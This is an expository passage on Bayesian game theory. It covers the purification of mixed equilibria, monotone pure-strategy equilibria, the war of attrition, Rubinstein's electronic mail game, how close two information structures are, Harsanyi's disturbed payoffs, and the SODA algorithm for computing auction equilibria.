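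If two players see only the same number, the condition fails. In matching pennies, for example, each player chooses 0 or 1, and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the choices match and pays 1 if they don't. A pure strategy determines a player's choice from the number, so the other player could predict that choice and win every time. Each player's best reply would earn 1, while their actual payoffs sum to zero, so in every pair of pure strategies someone could gain at least 1. It is still an equilibrium for both to toss fair coins.

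To purify an equilibrium, Hosoya and Yu need only the weaker condition that $o_i$ be atomless given any *one* other player's observation. For example, three players might observe $x$, $y$ and the fractional part of $x+y$, with $x$ and $y$ independent and uniform. Any two of these numbers determine the third, but each pair is independent, so the condition holds. The condition is enough because only one player deviates at a time, and that player sees only their own observation.

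### Exact purification

In *Private Information and Pure-Strategy Equilibria* (1982), Radner and Rosenthal proved that a game with finitely many players and actions has an exact pure equilibrium if each player's observation is atomless and independent of the other players' observations and payoffs. Milgrom and Weber's second theorem requires the observations to be independent only given a common state with finitely many values, such as high or low demand. Each player's payoff may depend on that state, the actions and the player's own observation.

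The tool behind both results is a 1951 theorem of Aryeh Dvoretzky, Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz. Take finitely many finite, atomless measures $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_m$ on the observations, and a behavioural strategy that plays each of finitely many actions $a$ with probability $p(o,a)$. Then some pure strategy $\beta$ satisfies

$$\mu_k\{o:\beta(o)=a\}=\int p(o,a)\,d\mu_k(o)\quad\text{for every } k \text{ and } a.$$

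The proof relies on Lyapunov's theorem. As $E$ runs through all measurable sets, the lists $(\mu_1(E),\dots,\mu_m(E))$ fill a convex set.

Return to the action taken with probability $t$ at observation $t$, and let it be a firm's decision to enter a market. Entry earns $t-K$, where $K$ depends on the rival's behaviour, and staying out earns 0. Two averages matter. The total probability of entry, which affects the rival, is $\int_0^1 t\,dt=\tfrac12$. The payoff-weighted average is $\int_0^1 t\cdot t\,dt=\tfrac13$. Now look for an interval $[a,a+\tfrac12]$ on which the firm could enter for certain. It has the right total probability, and its payoff-weighted average is

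$$\int_a^{a+1/2}t\,dt=\tfrac12\big(a+\tfrac14\big),$$

which equals 1/3 when $a=\tfrac5{12}$. If the firm enters exactly when $t$ lies in $[\tfrac5{12},\tfrac{11}{12}]$, it still earns $\tfrac13-\tfrac K2$ on average, whatever $K$ is, and the rival still faces entry half the time. (Neither strategy is optimal, since the firm should enter whenever $t>K$, but the theorem does not require optimality.)

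Such an interval exists for every strategy with total probability 1/2, because the average rises continuously from 1/8 to 3/8 as $a$ moves from 0 to 1/2, and no such strategy has an average outside that range.

The same interval works with a common state. Suppose demand is high or low with equal probability, and $t$ has density $2t$ when demand is high and $2(1-t)$ when it is low. The original strategy and the interval both lead to entry with probability 2/3 when demand is high and 1/3 when it is low. Each further requirement adds another measure to preserve. For instance, the average of $t^2$ times the entry probability is 1/4 under the original strategy but 0.233 under the interval. Preserving this average too would take a set with more pieces, and the theorem guarantees that such a set exists.

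To turn an equilibrium into a pure one, we apply the theorem to each player:

1. Choose a pure strategy that keeps the probability of every action the same in every state, and that at almost every observation uses only actions to which the equilibrium strategy gives positive probability.
2. The others face the same distribution of actions in each state as before. Since their payoffs don't depend on this player's observation, their best responses are unchanged.
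3. The player's own new actions are optimal, because an equilibrium strategy gives positive probability only to optimal actions, except on a null set.

Step 1 needs a slightly stronger result than the 1951 theorem. Khan, Rath and Sun (2006), in *The Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem and purification in atomless finite-action games*, pointed out that Milgrom and Weber had credited the 1951 work with this stronger result, and proved it themselves. They add one more function to the list, equal to 1 when an action has probability zero under the original strategy and 0 otherwise. Its average is zero under the original strategy, so its average must also be zero under the pure one. Balder (2007), in *Comments on purification in continuum games*, replied that this was a special case of a theorem he had already published for Young measures.

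For strategies that are not in equilibrium, keeping the action frequencies is not enough to keep the payoff. In an example from Khan and colleagues, a player observes a number in $[0,1]$ and always tosses a fair coin to choose between actions 0 and 1. The player earns 1 for playing 0 when the observation is below 1/2, and nothing otherwise. Tossing the coin earns 1/4 on average. Playing 1 below 1/2 and 0 above gives the same action frequencies but earns 0. This is why the pure strategy in the entry example also had to preserve the payoff-weighted average.

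Exact purification changes the distributional strategy. An observer with records of the firm's observations and decisions could easily tell the interval rule from the original one, but the rival has no reason to care which the firm uses.

### How correlation can prevent it

Suppose two players play matching pennies after one observes $x$ and the other observes $y$, where $(x,y)$ is drawn uniformly from the triangle $0\le x\le y\le1$. The prior has a density and each observation has an atomless distribution, but the game has no pure equilibrium.

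Let $g(y)$ be the probability that player 2 plays 1 at $y$ minus the probability that player 2 plays 0. After seeing $x$, player 1 can earn the absolute value of the average of $g$ over $[x,1]$. Either player can guarantee an expected payoff of zero by tossing a fair coin, so player 1 earns zero in equilibrium, and the average of $g$ over $[x,1]$ must be zero for almost every $x$. Then $\int_x^1 g(y)\,dy=0$ for every $x$, so $g$ is zero almost everywhere. A pure strategy would make $g$ equal to 1 or −1, so player 2's strategy can't be pure. The same argument applies to player 1, so in every equilibrium both players toss fair coins at almost every observation.

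Pure strategies can still come close to an equilibrium. If both players alternate between 0 and 1 on 100 strips of equal width, neither can gain more than 0.01 by deviating.

The density here is 2 on the triangle and 0 elsewhere, so we can treat the observations as independent if we set the stakes to 2 when $x\le y$ and 0 otherwise. Each player's payoff then depends on the other's observation, and correlation therefore causes the same difficulty as such payoffs. Player 1 cares about how often player 2 plays 1 and at which observations. There is thus a separate average to preserve for every $x$, and Lyapunov's theorem handles only finitely many averages.

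Radner and Rosenthal also gave examples of games with correlated observations and no pure equilibrium. In *On the purification of mixed strategies*, Yu, Hosoya and Maruyama (2018) rework the counterexamples of Aumann and colleagues. According to Hosoya and Yu, one example in that paper satisfies all the assumptions of their own theorem on pure epsilon-equilibria, yet exact purification fails.

### A continuum of actions

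Exact purification can also fail with independent observations if the actions form a continuum. Khan, Rath and Sun showed this in *On a private information game without pure strategy equilibria* (1999), where each of two players chooses an action in $[-1,1]$. The players' observations are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$, and each player's payoff is continuous and depends only on that player's own observation and the actions.

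A game of the same type based on matching pennies shows what goes wrong. Let $[b]_t$ be the number $b$ cut off at $-t$ and $t$. A player 1 who observes $t$ and plays $a$ against $b$ earns

$$-\big|\,t-|a|\,\big|+(t-a)\,[b]_t,$$

and player 2 has the same payoff with the roles exchanged and the sign of the second term reversed. The first term makes it best to play either $t$ or $-t$. Suppose there is a pure equilibrium, and let $s_i(t)=\pm1$ be the sign that player $i$ chooses. The expected value of player $i$'s action, cut off at $\pm t$, is

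$$Z_i(t)=\int_0^1 s_i(y)\min(y,t)\,dy,\qquad\text{so}\quad Z_i''=-s_i,\quad Z_i(0)=0,\quad Z_i'(1)=0.$$

Player 1's sign must be opposite to that of $Z_2$ wherever $Z_2$ is not zero, and player 2's must agree with that of $Z_1$. Therefore $Z_1''Z_2=|Z_2|$ and $Z_2''Z_1=-|Z_1|$. Integrating by parts twice shows that the two left-hand sides have the same integral, so

$$\int_0^1|Z_2|\,dt=-\int_0^1|Z_1|\,dt.$$

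Both integrals must be zero, so $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ vanish everywhere. Their second derivatives must then vanish too, which is impossible because these are 1 or −1. If the players may randomise, there is an equilibrium in which each player who observes $t$ plays $t$ or $-t$ with equal probability. The resulting actions are uniform on $[-1,1]$, and a pure strategy could match that distribution only by playing the positive action on half of every interval. As in the example of the oscillating bids, no measurable function does this.

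Countably many actions cause no such problem, as Hosoya and Yu note. For uncountable action sets, one remedy is a richer set of observations. Loeb and Sun (2006), in *Purification of measure-valued maps*, obtained exact purification for compact action sets when the observations form a Loeb space, a kind of probability space built with nonstandard analysis. Khan and Zhang later showed that pure equilibria are guaranteed exactly when the observation spaces are saturated. In a saturated space, no part with positive probability has all its events generated, up to null sets, by a countable family. The countably many intervals with rational endpoints generate all the events on the real line, so the real line is never saturated, and neither is any other complete separable metric space. Hosoya and Yu therefore read the result as a kind of impossibility theorem. Their approximate theorem does not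 require saturation, and its pure strategies use only finitely many actions.

He and colleagues put the condition on the payoffs instead, so they can keep ordinary observation spaces. Roughly, each player's density-weighted payoff must be a finite sum of products. In each product, one factor depends on the actions but uses coarser information than the players have, and the other does not depend on the actions. When action sets are compact and payoffs are continuous, this condition guarantees a pure equilibrium, even if observations are correlated and payoffs depend on everybody's observation. The condition is also necessary if pure equilibria are always to exist.

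Both games above meet the condition once each player also observes an irrelevant private number, uniform on $[0,1]$ and independent of everything else. A player can then choose one action when that number is below 1/2 and the other when it is above. I think this only partly answers the doubter, because choosing by the irrelevant number is equivalent to tossing a coin.

### Strategies that rise with the observation

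Purified strategies can look odd. For example, a firm might enter a market at middling observations and stay out at the highest, which few firms would do. Economists usually expect a bidder with a higher value to bid more, and some researchers look directly for equilibria in which this happens.

*Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria* (Athey, 2001) assumes a single crossing condition, which applies when all the other players use nondecreasing strategies. If a higher action is at least as good for a player as a lower one at some observation, it must also be at least as good at every higher observation, and if it is strictly better at the first observation, it must be strictly better at the higher ones. The player then has a nondecreasing best response to the others' strategies.

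With finitely many actions, a nondecreasing strategy is a step function, and a short list of the points where it jumps describes it. Take the auction with independent values uniform on $[0,4]$ and bids 0, 1 and 2. A strategy is a pair of jump points $x_1\le x_2$, at which the bid rises to 1 and then to 2. In a symmetric equilibrium with both jump points positive, a bidder at each one must be indifferent between the two bids, which gives

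$$x_1=\frac{x_1+x_2}{x_2},\qquad x_2=\frac{8+x_2-x_1}{4-x_1}.$$

The pair $x_1=\tfrac43$, $x_2=4$ solves both equations, and is the equilibrium that we earlier guessed and checked.

In general, the possible lists of jump points form a compact convex set in a finite-dimensional space. Athey shows that the lists that represent best responses also form a convex set. For example, if a bidder is indifferent between two bids over a range of values, the jump between them can come anywhere in that range. Averaging two strategies now means averaging their jump points, which cannot produce an illegal bid. Kakutani's theorem then gives an equilibrium with no randomisation to remove.

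For a continuum of actions, Athey takes ever finer lists of actions and then the limit of the equilibria. Nondecreasing functions can't oscillate faster and faster, as the earlier sequences of functions could, so any bounded sequence of them has a subsequence that converges to a nondecreasing function. If payoffs are continuous, the limit is an equilibrium. Athey extends the argument to first-price auctions, where payoffs jump. Observations may be correlated and payoffs may depend on other players' observations, as long as single crossing holds.

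David McAdams extended this in 2003 to observations and actions with several components, such as bids for several units. Reny (2011), in *On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games*, then showed that neither had needed to prove convexity, because a fixed-point theorem of Samuel Eilenberg and Deane Montgomery requires only that the set of best responses be contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point within itself.

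Reny's contraction changes any nondecreasing best response $s$ into the largest one, $\bar s$. The intermediate strategies follow $s$ below a threshold and $\bar s$ above it, and the threshold moves from the top of the range of observations to the bottom. These strategies are nondecreasing because $\bar s$ is never below $s$, and they are best responses because they are optimal at almost every observation. The change is continuous because the distribution of observations is atomless. The contraction does not use single crossing, which only helps to ensure that nondecreasing best responses exist.

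The analyst may also choose what counts as a higher observation. McAdams found a uniform-price auction with risk-averse bidders that has no monotone equilibrium when one observation ranks above another only if it is higher in every component. Reny proves that such auctions have a monotone equilibrium under a different order. This approach fails when no order makes best responses monotone. In the triangle game, if player 1 plays 0 below some cutoff under 1/2 and 1 above it, player 2's best reply is 1 at low observations and 0 at high ones. The game has no pure equilibrium, so no reordering can produce a monotone one.

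Stronger assumptions also give uniqueness. Su and Xu (2026), in *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium*, assume that each player's payoff is strongly concave in their own action, so the best action is unique and nobody has a reason to randomise. If best responses also react weakly enough to changes in rivals' strategies, the map from strategies to best responses is a contraction, which brings any two profiles closer together. The map then has exactly one fixed point, which is the game's only equilibrium.

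## How equilibria change when the information changes

Weber got the idea of a distributional strategy from the war of attrition. He expected the pure equilibrium with private values to approach the randomised equilibrium as the differences in private values vanish, and calculating both equilibria confirms this.

### The war of attrition

In the war of attrition, two players compete for one prize, and each decides how long to hold out. Each loses 1 per unit of time until one quits and the other takes the prize. Metzger (2011), in *Invader Strategies in the War of Attrition with Private Information*, credits the game to John Maynard Smith, who introduced it in 1974 as a contest between animals.

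Suppose first that both players know the prize is worth $v$ to each of them. In a symmetric equilibrium the quitting time can't be predictable, because each player would gain by waiting a moment longer than the other. Players must therefore randomise, and a player who is still waiting must be indifferent between quitting now and holding out for another short time $dt$. Holding out costs $dt$ and wins $v$ if the rival quits in that time. The rival must therefore quit at the constant rate $1/v$, so the probability of quitting by time $t$ is

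$$1-e^{-t/v}.$$

Against such a rival, a player who is ready to wait until $t$ wins $v$ with probability $1-e^{-t/v}$ and has expected waiting costs of $v(1-e^{-t/v})$, so every choice of $t$ gives an expected payoff of zero.

Now let the players' values be private and independent, with distribution function $G$ and density $g$ on a short interval $[v,v+\delta]$. Maynard Smith and two colleagues solved this case in 1978. In the symmetric equilibrium, a player with value $x$ waits until

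$$b(x)=\int_v^x\frac{y\,g(y)}{1-G(y)}\,dy.$$

The strategy is pure, and players with higher values wait longer. We can check that it is an equilibrium with an argument from Krishna and Morgan (1994), *An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction*. Suppose a player with value $x$ waits as long as someone with value $z$ would. The derivative of the expected payoff with respect to $z$ is $(x-z)\,g(z)$, which is positive when $z$ is below $x$ and negative when it is above, so $z=x$ is best. Krishna and Morgan extend the result to correlated observations, as long as the correlation isn't too strong.

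If values are uniform on $[0,1]$, for example, the formula gives $b(x)=-\ln(1-x)-x$. A player with value 0.9 will wait until 1.4, longer than the prize is worth, because quitting does not recover the time already spent.

To see what happens as the interval shrinks, note that $y$ in the integral always lies between $v$ and $v+\delta$, and that the integral of $g/(1-G)$ is $-\ln(1-G)$. So

$$-v\ln(1-G(x))\;\le\;b(x)\;\le\;-(v+\delta)\ln(1-G(x)).$$

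The number $G(x)$ is the player's rank among the possible values, and it is uniform on $[0,1]$. This makes $-\ln(1-G(x))$ an exponential random variable with mean 1. The quitting time lies between $v$ and $v+\delta$ times that variable, so its distribution converges to the exponential distribution with mean $v$, which is the randomised equilibrium. The table gives quitting times for $v=1$ and values uniform on $[1,1+\delta]$:

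| rank of the player's value | $\delta=1$ | $\delta=0.1$ | limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.291 | 0.288 |
| 0.5 | 0.886 | 0.712 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 3.705 | 2.443 | 2.303 |

Because the values converge to $v$, the joint distributions of value and quitting time also converge, even though the functions $b$ keep getting steeper.

The limit has some properties that the equilibria approaching it lack. Metzger shows that the randomised equilibrium is stable against every small change in how a population plays. With any amount of private information, however, there is a strategy close to the pure equilibrium that, once most of the population plays it, does better than the equilibrium strategy for players with some values.

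### Limits of equilibria

The fourth theorem in *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information* shows that if a sequence of games converges to a limit game, and equilibria of those games also converge, their limit is an equilibrium of the limit game. Weber recalls that the theorem covers the war of attrition as a special case. According to Einy, Haimanko and Tumendemberel (2009), in *Continuity of the value and optimal strategies when common priors change*, the theorem requires a prior that is sufficiently spread out over the product of the players' types. This condition always holds when the sets of types are countable.

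Suppose that the marginals $F_i^k$ of the $k$-th game converge weakly to $F_i$, and that its density-weighted payoffs converge uniformly to the bounded, continuous density-weighted payoffs of the limit game. Let $\sigma^k$ be an equilibrium of the $k$-th game, and suppose that $\sigma^k$ converges weakly to $\sigma$.

1. The marginal of $\sigma_i$ is the limit of the $F_i^k$, which is $F_i$, so $\sigma_i$ is a strategy in the limit game.
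2. Expected payoffs converge, because each is the integral of a nearly continuous function against a product of weakly converging measures.
3. Take any other strategy $\rho_i$ in the limit game. It has the wrong marginal for the $k$-th game, so we need a counterpart there. Since $F_i^k$ is close to $F_i$, we can pair draws from the two distributions so that partners are usually close together. A player who observes $o$ in the $k$-th game draws a partner $o'$ and does what $\rho_i$ prescribes at $o'$. These strategies $\rho_i^k$ converge to $\rho_i$.
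4. In the $k$-th game, $\rho_i^k$ earns no more than $\sigma_i^k$ against $\sigma_{-i}^k$. Both payoffs converge, so $\rho_i$ earns no more than $\sigma_i$ in the limit game.

Without a density, the theorem can fail even if the game never changes. Suppose two players see the same uniform number and choose 0, 1 or a safe action. The safe action earns 0.75, and matching on 0 or 1 earns 1. For every $n$, it is an equilibrium for both to play the $n$-th binary digit of the number. These equilibria converge weakly to a profile in which each player tosses a separate fair coin. Each then earns 0.5 on average and would switch to the safe action.

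When action sets are compact, some subsequence of the equilibria always converges. The war of attrition lacks this guarantee. Krishna and Morgan prove that waiting times grow without bound as the value approaches the top of its range, even if the prize is worth a finite amount there. The two-sided bound on $b$ provides the guarantee instead. With $v=1$ and $\delta$ at most 0.1, the probability of waiting longer than 10 is at most about 0.0001 in every game of the sequence, so no probability escapes to infinity. Very long waits are also too rare to distort the average payoffs. Ties, where payoffs jump, have probability zero in the limit.

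Imposing a deadline $T$ would make the set of waiting times compact, but it would also change the equilibrium. Suppose the prize is worth $v$ to both players and they split it if both last until $T$. Each player then quits at rate $1/v$ until $T-v/2$, and anyone still in the game at that point waits until $T$, at a further cost of $v/2$, for half the prize. With $v=1$ and $T=10$, each player waits until $T$ with probability below 0.0001, and as $T$ grows the strategies converge to the exponential one.

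The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium of the limit game a sequence approaches. *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition* (Nalebuff and Riley, 1985) shows that the game with private values generally has a continuum of asymmetric equilibria too. As the private differences vanish, these equilibria can approach ones in which one player quits at once with some probability $p$ and both otherwise quit at rate $1/v$.

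### The electronic mail game

The converse of the theorem is false, because an equilibrium of the limit game need not be close to equilibria of the games that approach it. Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game of 1989 is a counterexample. The version below simplifies the payoffs in Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2022, *Rubinstein's Proof*).

A joint project is good with probability 0.49 and bad with probability 0.51. Two players each decide whether to invest. If the project is good and both invest, each earns 2. A player who invests in any other case loses 4, and a player who stays out earns 0. If both players know whether the project is good, there is an equilibrium in which both invest when it is good and stay out when it is bad.

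Now suppose only player 1 learns this directly. If the project is good, player 1's computer sends a message to player 2's, which automatically confirms it. Player 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message gets lost with small probability $\varepsilon$, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Each player sees how many messages their own computer has sent, $T_1$ or $T_2$.

For every positive $\varepsilon$, nobody ever invests in equilibrium:

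- If $T_1=0$, the project is bad, and player 1 stays out.
- If $T_2=0$, either the project is bad or the first message got lost. The former is more likely, so player 2 stays out.
- If $T_1=1$, either player 1's message got lost or it arrived and the confirmation got lost. The first possibility has probability $1/(2-\varepsilon)$, which is more than half, because a message must arrive before its confirmation can go astray. In that case $T_2=0$ and player 2 stays out. Investing therefore earns less than $\tfrac12(-4)+\tfrac12(2)=-1$.
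- The same calculation applies to player 2 when $T_2=1$, then to player 1 when $T_1=2$, and so on for every number of messages.

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a good project, the computers exchange about 100 messages on average. With probability 0.99, both players know that the project is good, yet neither invests. As $\varepsilon$ tends to zero, the equilibria converge to never investing, which is an equilibrium of the limit game, as the theorem implies. The limit game also has an equilibrium in which both invest in good projects, but no sequence of equilibria with $\varepsilon>0$ converges to it as $\varepsilon$ tends to zero.

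The players would do better with less information. If the exchange stopped after player 1's first message, player 1 would invest in a good project and player 2 would invest after receiving the message. Player 1's expected payoff from investing would be $2(1-\varepsilon)-4\varepsilon$, which is positive whenever $\varepsilon$ is below 1/3. The automatic confirmations destroy this equilibrium because, when no confirmation arrives, player 1 thinks the message was probably lost.

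Approximate equilibria are less sensitive to changes in information if we measure losses ex ante, before the observations arrive. Suppose the computers send confirmations again, and players invest whenever their computer has sent at least one message. Only player 1 at $T_1=1$ makes a mistake, and loses about 1 by it. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ that observation has probability just under 0.01, so the ex-ante loss is just under 0.01. Einy and colleagues report a general result by Engl for countably many types. If two priors give nearly the same probability to every event, every equilibrium under one has an ex-ante epsilon-equilibrium with similar payoffs under the other. No such approximation is available here in the interim sense, where losses are measured after the observations arrive, because player 1 would still lose about 1 after seeing $T_1=1$.

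### When two information structures are close

Requiring each player's own information to change very little is not enough to avoid the problem, as Monderer and Samet (1996) show in *Proximity of Information in Games with Incomplete Information*. In a version of their example, chance draws an integer whose probability falls by 1% with each step away from 0. Player 1 learns only which of the pairs $\dots,\{-2,-1\},\{0,1\},\{2,3\},\dots$ contains it, while player 2 learns which of the pairs $\dots,\{-1,0\},\{1,2\},\dots$ does. Each player can bet on "even" or "odd", which earns 6 if the bet is right, or cooperate, which earns 4 if both do. A bet is right about half the time and so earns about 3 on average, which makes it an equilibrium for both players to cooperate everywhere.

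Now let player 1 learn the number exactly when it is 1000 or 1001, which happens less than once in a million draws. At 1000 player 1 bets on "even" and earns 6. Player 2, seeing the pair $\{999,1000\}$, now expects only about 2 from cooperating, and bets as well. So does player 1 at $\{998,999\}$, and so on for every lower number. The same reasoning applies upwards from 1001. In the unique equilibrium, nobody cooperates at any number, and payoffs fall from 4 to about 3 almost everywhere. Monderer and Samet find in their version that the probability of cooperating stays below 0.04 even if players make small mistakes, with choices up to 0.1 short of the best at each observation.

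Their remedy is to look at what players believe about one another. A player $p$-believes an event if its conditional probability, given the player's observation, is at least $p$. The event is common $p$-belief if everyone $p$-believes it, everyone $p$-believes that everyone does, and so on. With $p=1$ this is essentially common knowledge. In the mail game, "the project is good" is never common 1/2-belief, for the same reason that nobody invests. In the variant with a single message, the same event is common $(1-\varepsilon)$-belief once the message arrives.

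Monderer and Samet treat two information structures as close if, with high probability, the players have a strong common belief that each of them has nearly the same information in both. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris gave a corresponding condition for changes in the prior in *Payoff Continuity in Incomplete Information Games* (1998). Two priors are strategically close exactly when they assign similar probabilities to all events and, with high probability, it is approximately common knowledge that they assign similar *conditional* probabilities to all events.

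To see why this suffices, let $E$ be an event that is common $(1-\varepsilon)$-belief whenever it occurs, and on which nobody's conditional probabilities have changed by more than $\varepsilon$. Players with observations in $E$ follow the old equilibrium, and the others play an equilibrium of the game that remains. A player with an observation in $E$ believes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ that the others' observations are in $E$ too. If payoffs lie between $-M$ and $M$, the chance that they aren't changes the payoff of any action by at most $2\varepsilon M$, and the altered conditional probabilities change it by at most another $2\varepsilon M$. Each action's payoff therefore changes by at most $4\varepsilon M$, so the old action is within $8\varepsilon M$ of the best one at every observation in $E$.

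The condition is also necessary for the result to hold in all games with bounded payoffs, but it guarantees only approximate equilibria. Kambhampati (2025), in *Payoff Continuity in Games of Incomplete Information Across Models of Knowledge*, notes that if players must optimise exactly, the only notion of closeness that works for every game is one under which no two different information structures are close.

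Monderer and Samet hold the prior fixed and vary which states each player can tell apart, whereas Kajii and Morris hold the types fixed and vary the prior. The two approaches are hard to compare because the prior depends on how the types are labelled. For example, swapping the labels "good" and "bad" on player 2's observations changes the joint distribution drastically without changing the game. Kajii and Morris conjectured that two information structures are close in Monderer and Samet's sense if and only if some labelling of the types makes the priors close in their own sense. Kambhampati proved this in December 2025. The proof gives a type from one structure and a type from the other the same label if each contains more than half of the other's probability, so no type can be matched with two others. Under this labelling, the two distances differ by a factor of at most $n+1$ in a game with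 $n$ players.

*Topologies on types* (2006) draws a related distinction using players' beliefs, their beliefs about others' beliefs, and so on. If each level of beliefs converges, limits behave as they do in Milgrom and Weber's theorem. The converse requires a stronger form of convergence, as the mail game shows.

None of this is necessary in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If no event's probability changes by more than $d$, the payoff of any fixed pair of strategies changes by at most $2Md$. A strategy that guaranteed player 1 some amount before the change therefore still guarantees that amount minus $2Md$. Einy and colleagues conclude that the value of the game, meaning the payoff each side can guarantee, changes by at most $2Md$, and that a strategy that was optimal before the change is within $4Md$ of optimal after it. With payoffs between −1 and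 1 and $d=0.01$, these bounds are 0.02 and 0.04. Players with opposed interests have nothing to coordinate, so doubt at one observation can't spread to the others.

### Harsanyi's disturbed payoffs

Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, had already used vanishing private information to explain randomised equilibria. Suppose two firms each decide whether to enter a market. A firm earns 1 if it enters alone, loses 2 if both enter, and earns 0 if it stays out. In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm enters with probability 1/3, which leaves the other indifferent between entering and staying out. But an indifferent firm has no obvious reason to enter with exactly that probability.

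Now let each firm privately learn a small extra profit from entering, $\delta t$, where $t$ is uniform on $[0,1]$ and independent of the other firm's. If the rival enters with probability $q$, a firm enters when $1-3q+\delta t$ is positive. In a symmetric equilibrium the probability that this happens must itself be $q$, which gives

$$q=\frac{1+\delta}{3+\delta}.$$

With $\delta=0.1$, a firm enters when $t$ is above 0.645, so the entry probability $q$ is 0.355. With $\delta=0.01$, $q$ is 0.336, and it approaches 1/3 as $\delta$ goes to 0. Except at the cutoff, each firm strictly prefers the action it takes, but its choice looks random to its rival. This is a better answer to the doubt about purification than an irrelevant private number, because the firm has a reason to act on what it observes.

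By Milgrom and Weber's theorem, limits of equilibria like these are equilibria of the undisturbed game. Conversely, Harsanyi proved that for almost all finite games, under mild conditions on the independent disturbances, every equilibrium, randomised or not, is the limit of pure equilibria of the disturbed games. The mail game doesn't contradict this, because its players doubt whether the project is good at all. In Harsanyi's setting, if the disturbances are bounded, it is common knowledge that everyone's payoffs are close to the original ones.

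The exceptional games do matter. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if both choose 1 and 0 otherwise. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium, since neither gains by switching alone. Add a disturbance $\delta t$ to the payoff from choosing 1, with $t$ uniform on $[-1,1]$. The disturbance is positive half the time, so each player chooses 1 at least half the time, which gives the other a reason to choose 1 more often. For any positive $\delta$ below 1/2, the only equilibrium is for both to always choose 1, so the equilibrium at 0 disappears however small $\delta$ is.

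Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024), in *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, use such disappearances to choose among the equilibria of games with several stages. They add an independent disturbance with a large range to each player's payoff at every possible end of the game. This is meant to settle what a player should infer after a move that has probability zero in equilibrium, which an ordinary distributional strategy leaves open.

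## Computing equilibria with discretised strategies

Milgrom and Weber's existence proof doesn't show how to find an equilibrium, but standard optimisation algorithms work well under the convexity and linearity it relies on. Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner used these properties in 2022 to build SODA, a solver for auctions. The final version of their paper is *Computing Bayes–Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games via Simultaneous Online Dual Averaging* (2025).

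### The approximation game

SODA replaces each player's observations and actions with finite grids, usually of 64 points each. A distributional strategy is then a 64 × 64 matrix with fixed row sums, like the 3 × 3 matrices of the small auction. If payoffs depend on something nobody observes, such as the amount of oil under a tract, SODA discretises that quantity too. It computes expected payoffs with the weighted formula for correlated observations.

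Bichler and colleagues call the result the approximation game. Each player chooses a matrix with the right row sums, and the game's Nash equilibria are exactly the Bayes-Nash equilibria of the auction on the grid.

The small auction is itself an approximation game for the variant in which values are uniform on $[0,4]$ and the legal bids are 0, 1 and 2. Each value is rounded to the nearest of 0, 2 and 4, so values below 1 become 0, values between 1 and 3 become 2, and the rest become 4. The grid values have probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, as in the small auction.

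The computation needed for the payoffs grows quickly with finer grids and more bidders. In general the sum has $K\cdot L^n$ terms for $K$ observations, $L$ bids and $n$ bidders. With 64 observations and 64 bids, that is about 260,000 terms for two bidders and 17 million for three. The computation stops growing with $n$ if the bidders are symmetric, their values are independent and the auction sells one object. Computing a bidder's payoff then requires only the probability of beating the highest rival bid, which follows from the column totals of a single matrix.

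Ties also need attention, because they are common on a grid. Two bidders who bid half their value in the small auction tie with probability 3/8. For their experiments Bichler and colleagues chose a rule under which nobody wins a tie, because it worked better than a coin toss. Heymann and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *An empirical study of Fictitious Play for estimating Nash equilibria*, recommend the same rule and tested it on an auction with a known answer. Two bidders each have value 0 or 1 with equal probability and may bid anything in $[0,1]$. In equilibrium a bidder with value 0 bids 0, and a bidder with value 1 randomises, bidding at most $b$ with probability $b/(1-b)$ for $b$ up to 1/2. Such a bid wins with probability

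$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\frac{b}{1-b}=\frac{1}{2(1-b)}$$

and so earns 1/2 whatever $b$ is. On a grid, their algorithm came close to this distribution when nobody won ties. It did not when every highest bidder got an object, or when tied bidders split one.

### One round of the algorithm

All players start with some matrix, for example one that spreads each row evenly. Each round then has three steps:

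1. For each player, compute the payoff table $c(o,b)$, the expected payoff from bidding $b$ with observation $o$ against the others' current matrices. Because payoffs are linear in the player's own matrix, this table is also the gradient, the direction in which the payoff rises fastest.
2. Shift weight within each row towards the bids with higher payoffs. All players do this at the same time.
3. Measure each player's utility loss, and stop if it is small enough.

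The version of SODA that uses an entropic regulariser has a simple formula for step 2. If $F(o)$ is the probability of observation $o$ and $\eta_t$ is the step size in round $t$, the new matrix is

$$s^{t+1}(o,b)=F(o)\,\frac{s^t(o,b)\,e^{\eta_t c(o,b)}}{\sum_{b'}s^t(o,b')\,e^{\eta_t c(o,b')}}.$$

Suppose both bidders in the small auction start by spreading each row evenly over the three bids, and that a coin toss still breaks ties. The opponent then bids 0, 1 or 2 with probability 1/3 each, so these bids win with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. With step size 1, the first round looks like this:

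| | payoff of bid 0 | bid 1 | bid 2 | new share of bid 0 | bid 1 | bid 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **value 0** | 0 | −0.50 | −1.67 | 0.557 | 0.338 | 0.105 |
| **value 2** | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.345 | 0.408 | 0.247 |
| **value 4** | 0.67 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 0.166 | 0.382 | 0.452 |

For value 4, the exponentials of the payoffs are 1.95, 4.48 and 5.29, which add up to 11.72. Dividing by the sum gives shares of about 0.17, 0.38 and 0.45. The row has probability 1/4, so its new entries are 0.0415, 0.0956 and 0.1129, which again add up to 0.25.

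Each row always sums to $F(o)$, because adding the numerator of the formula over all bids gives the denominator, which leaves $F(o)$. Dividing by the total of the whole matrix instead would break the marginal condition, and the bidder's strategy would again change the probabilities of their own values. After this one round, value 4 would have probability 0.54 instead of 0.25, because its payoffs are the highest.

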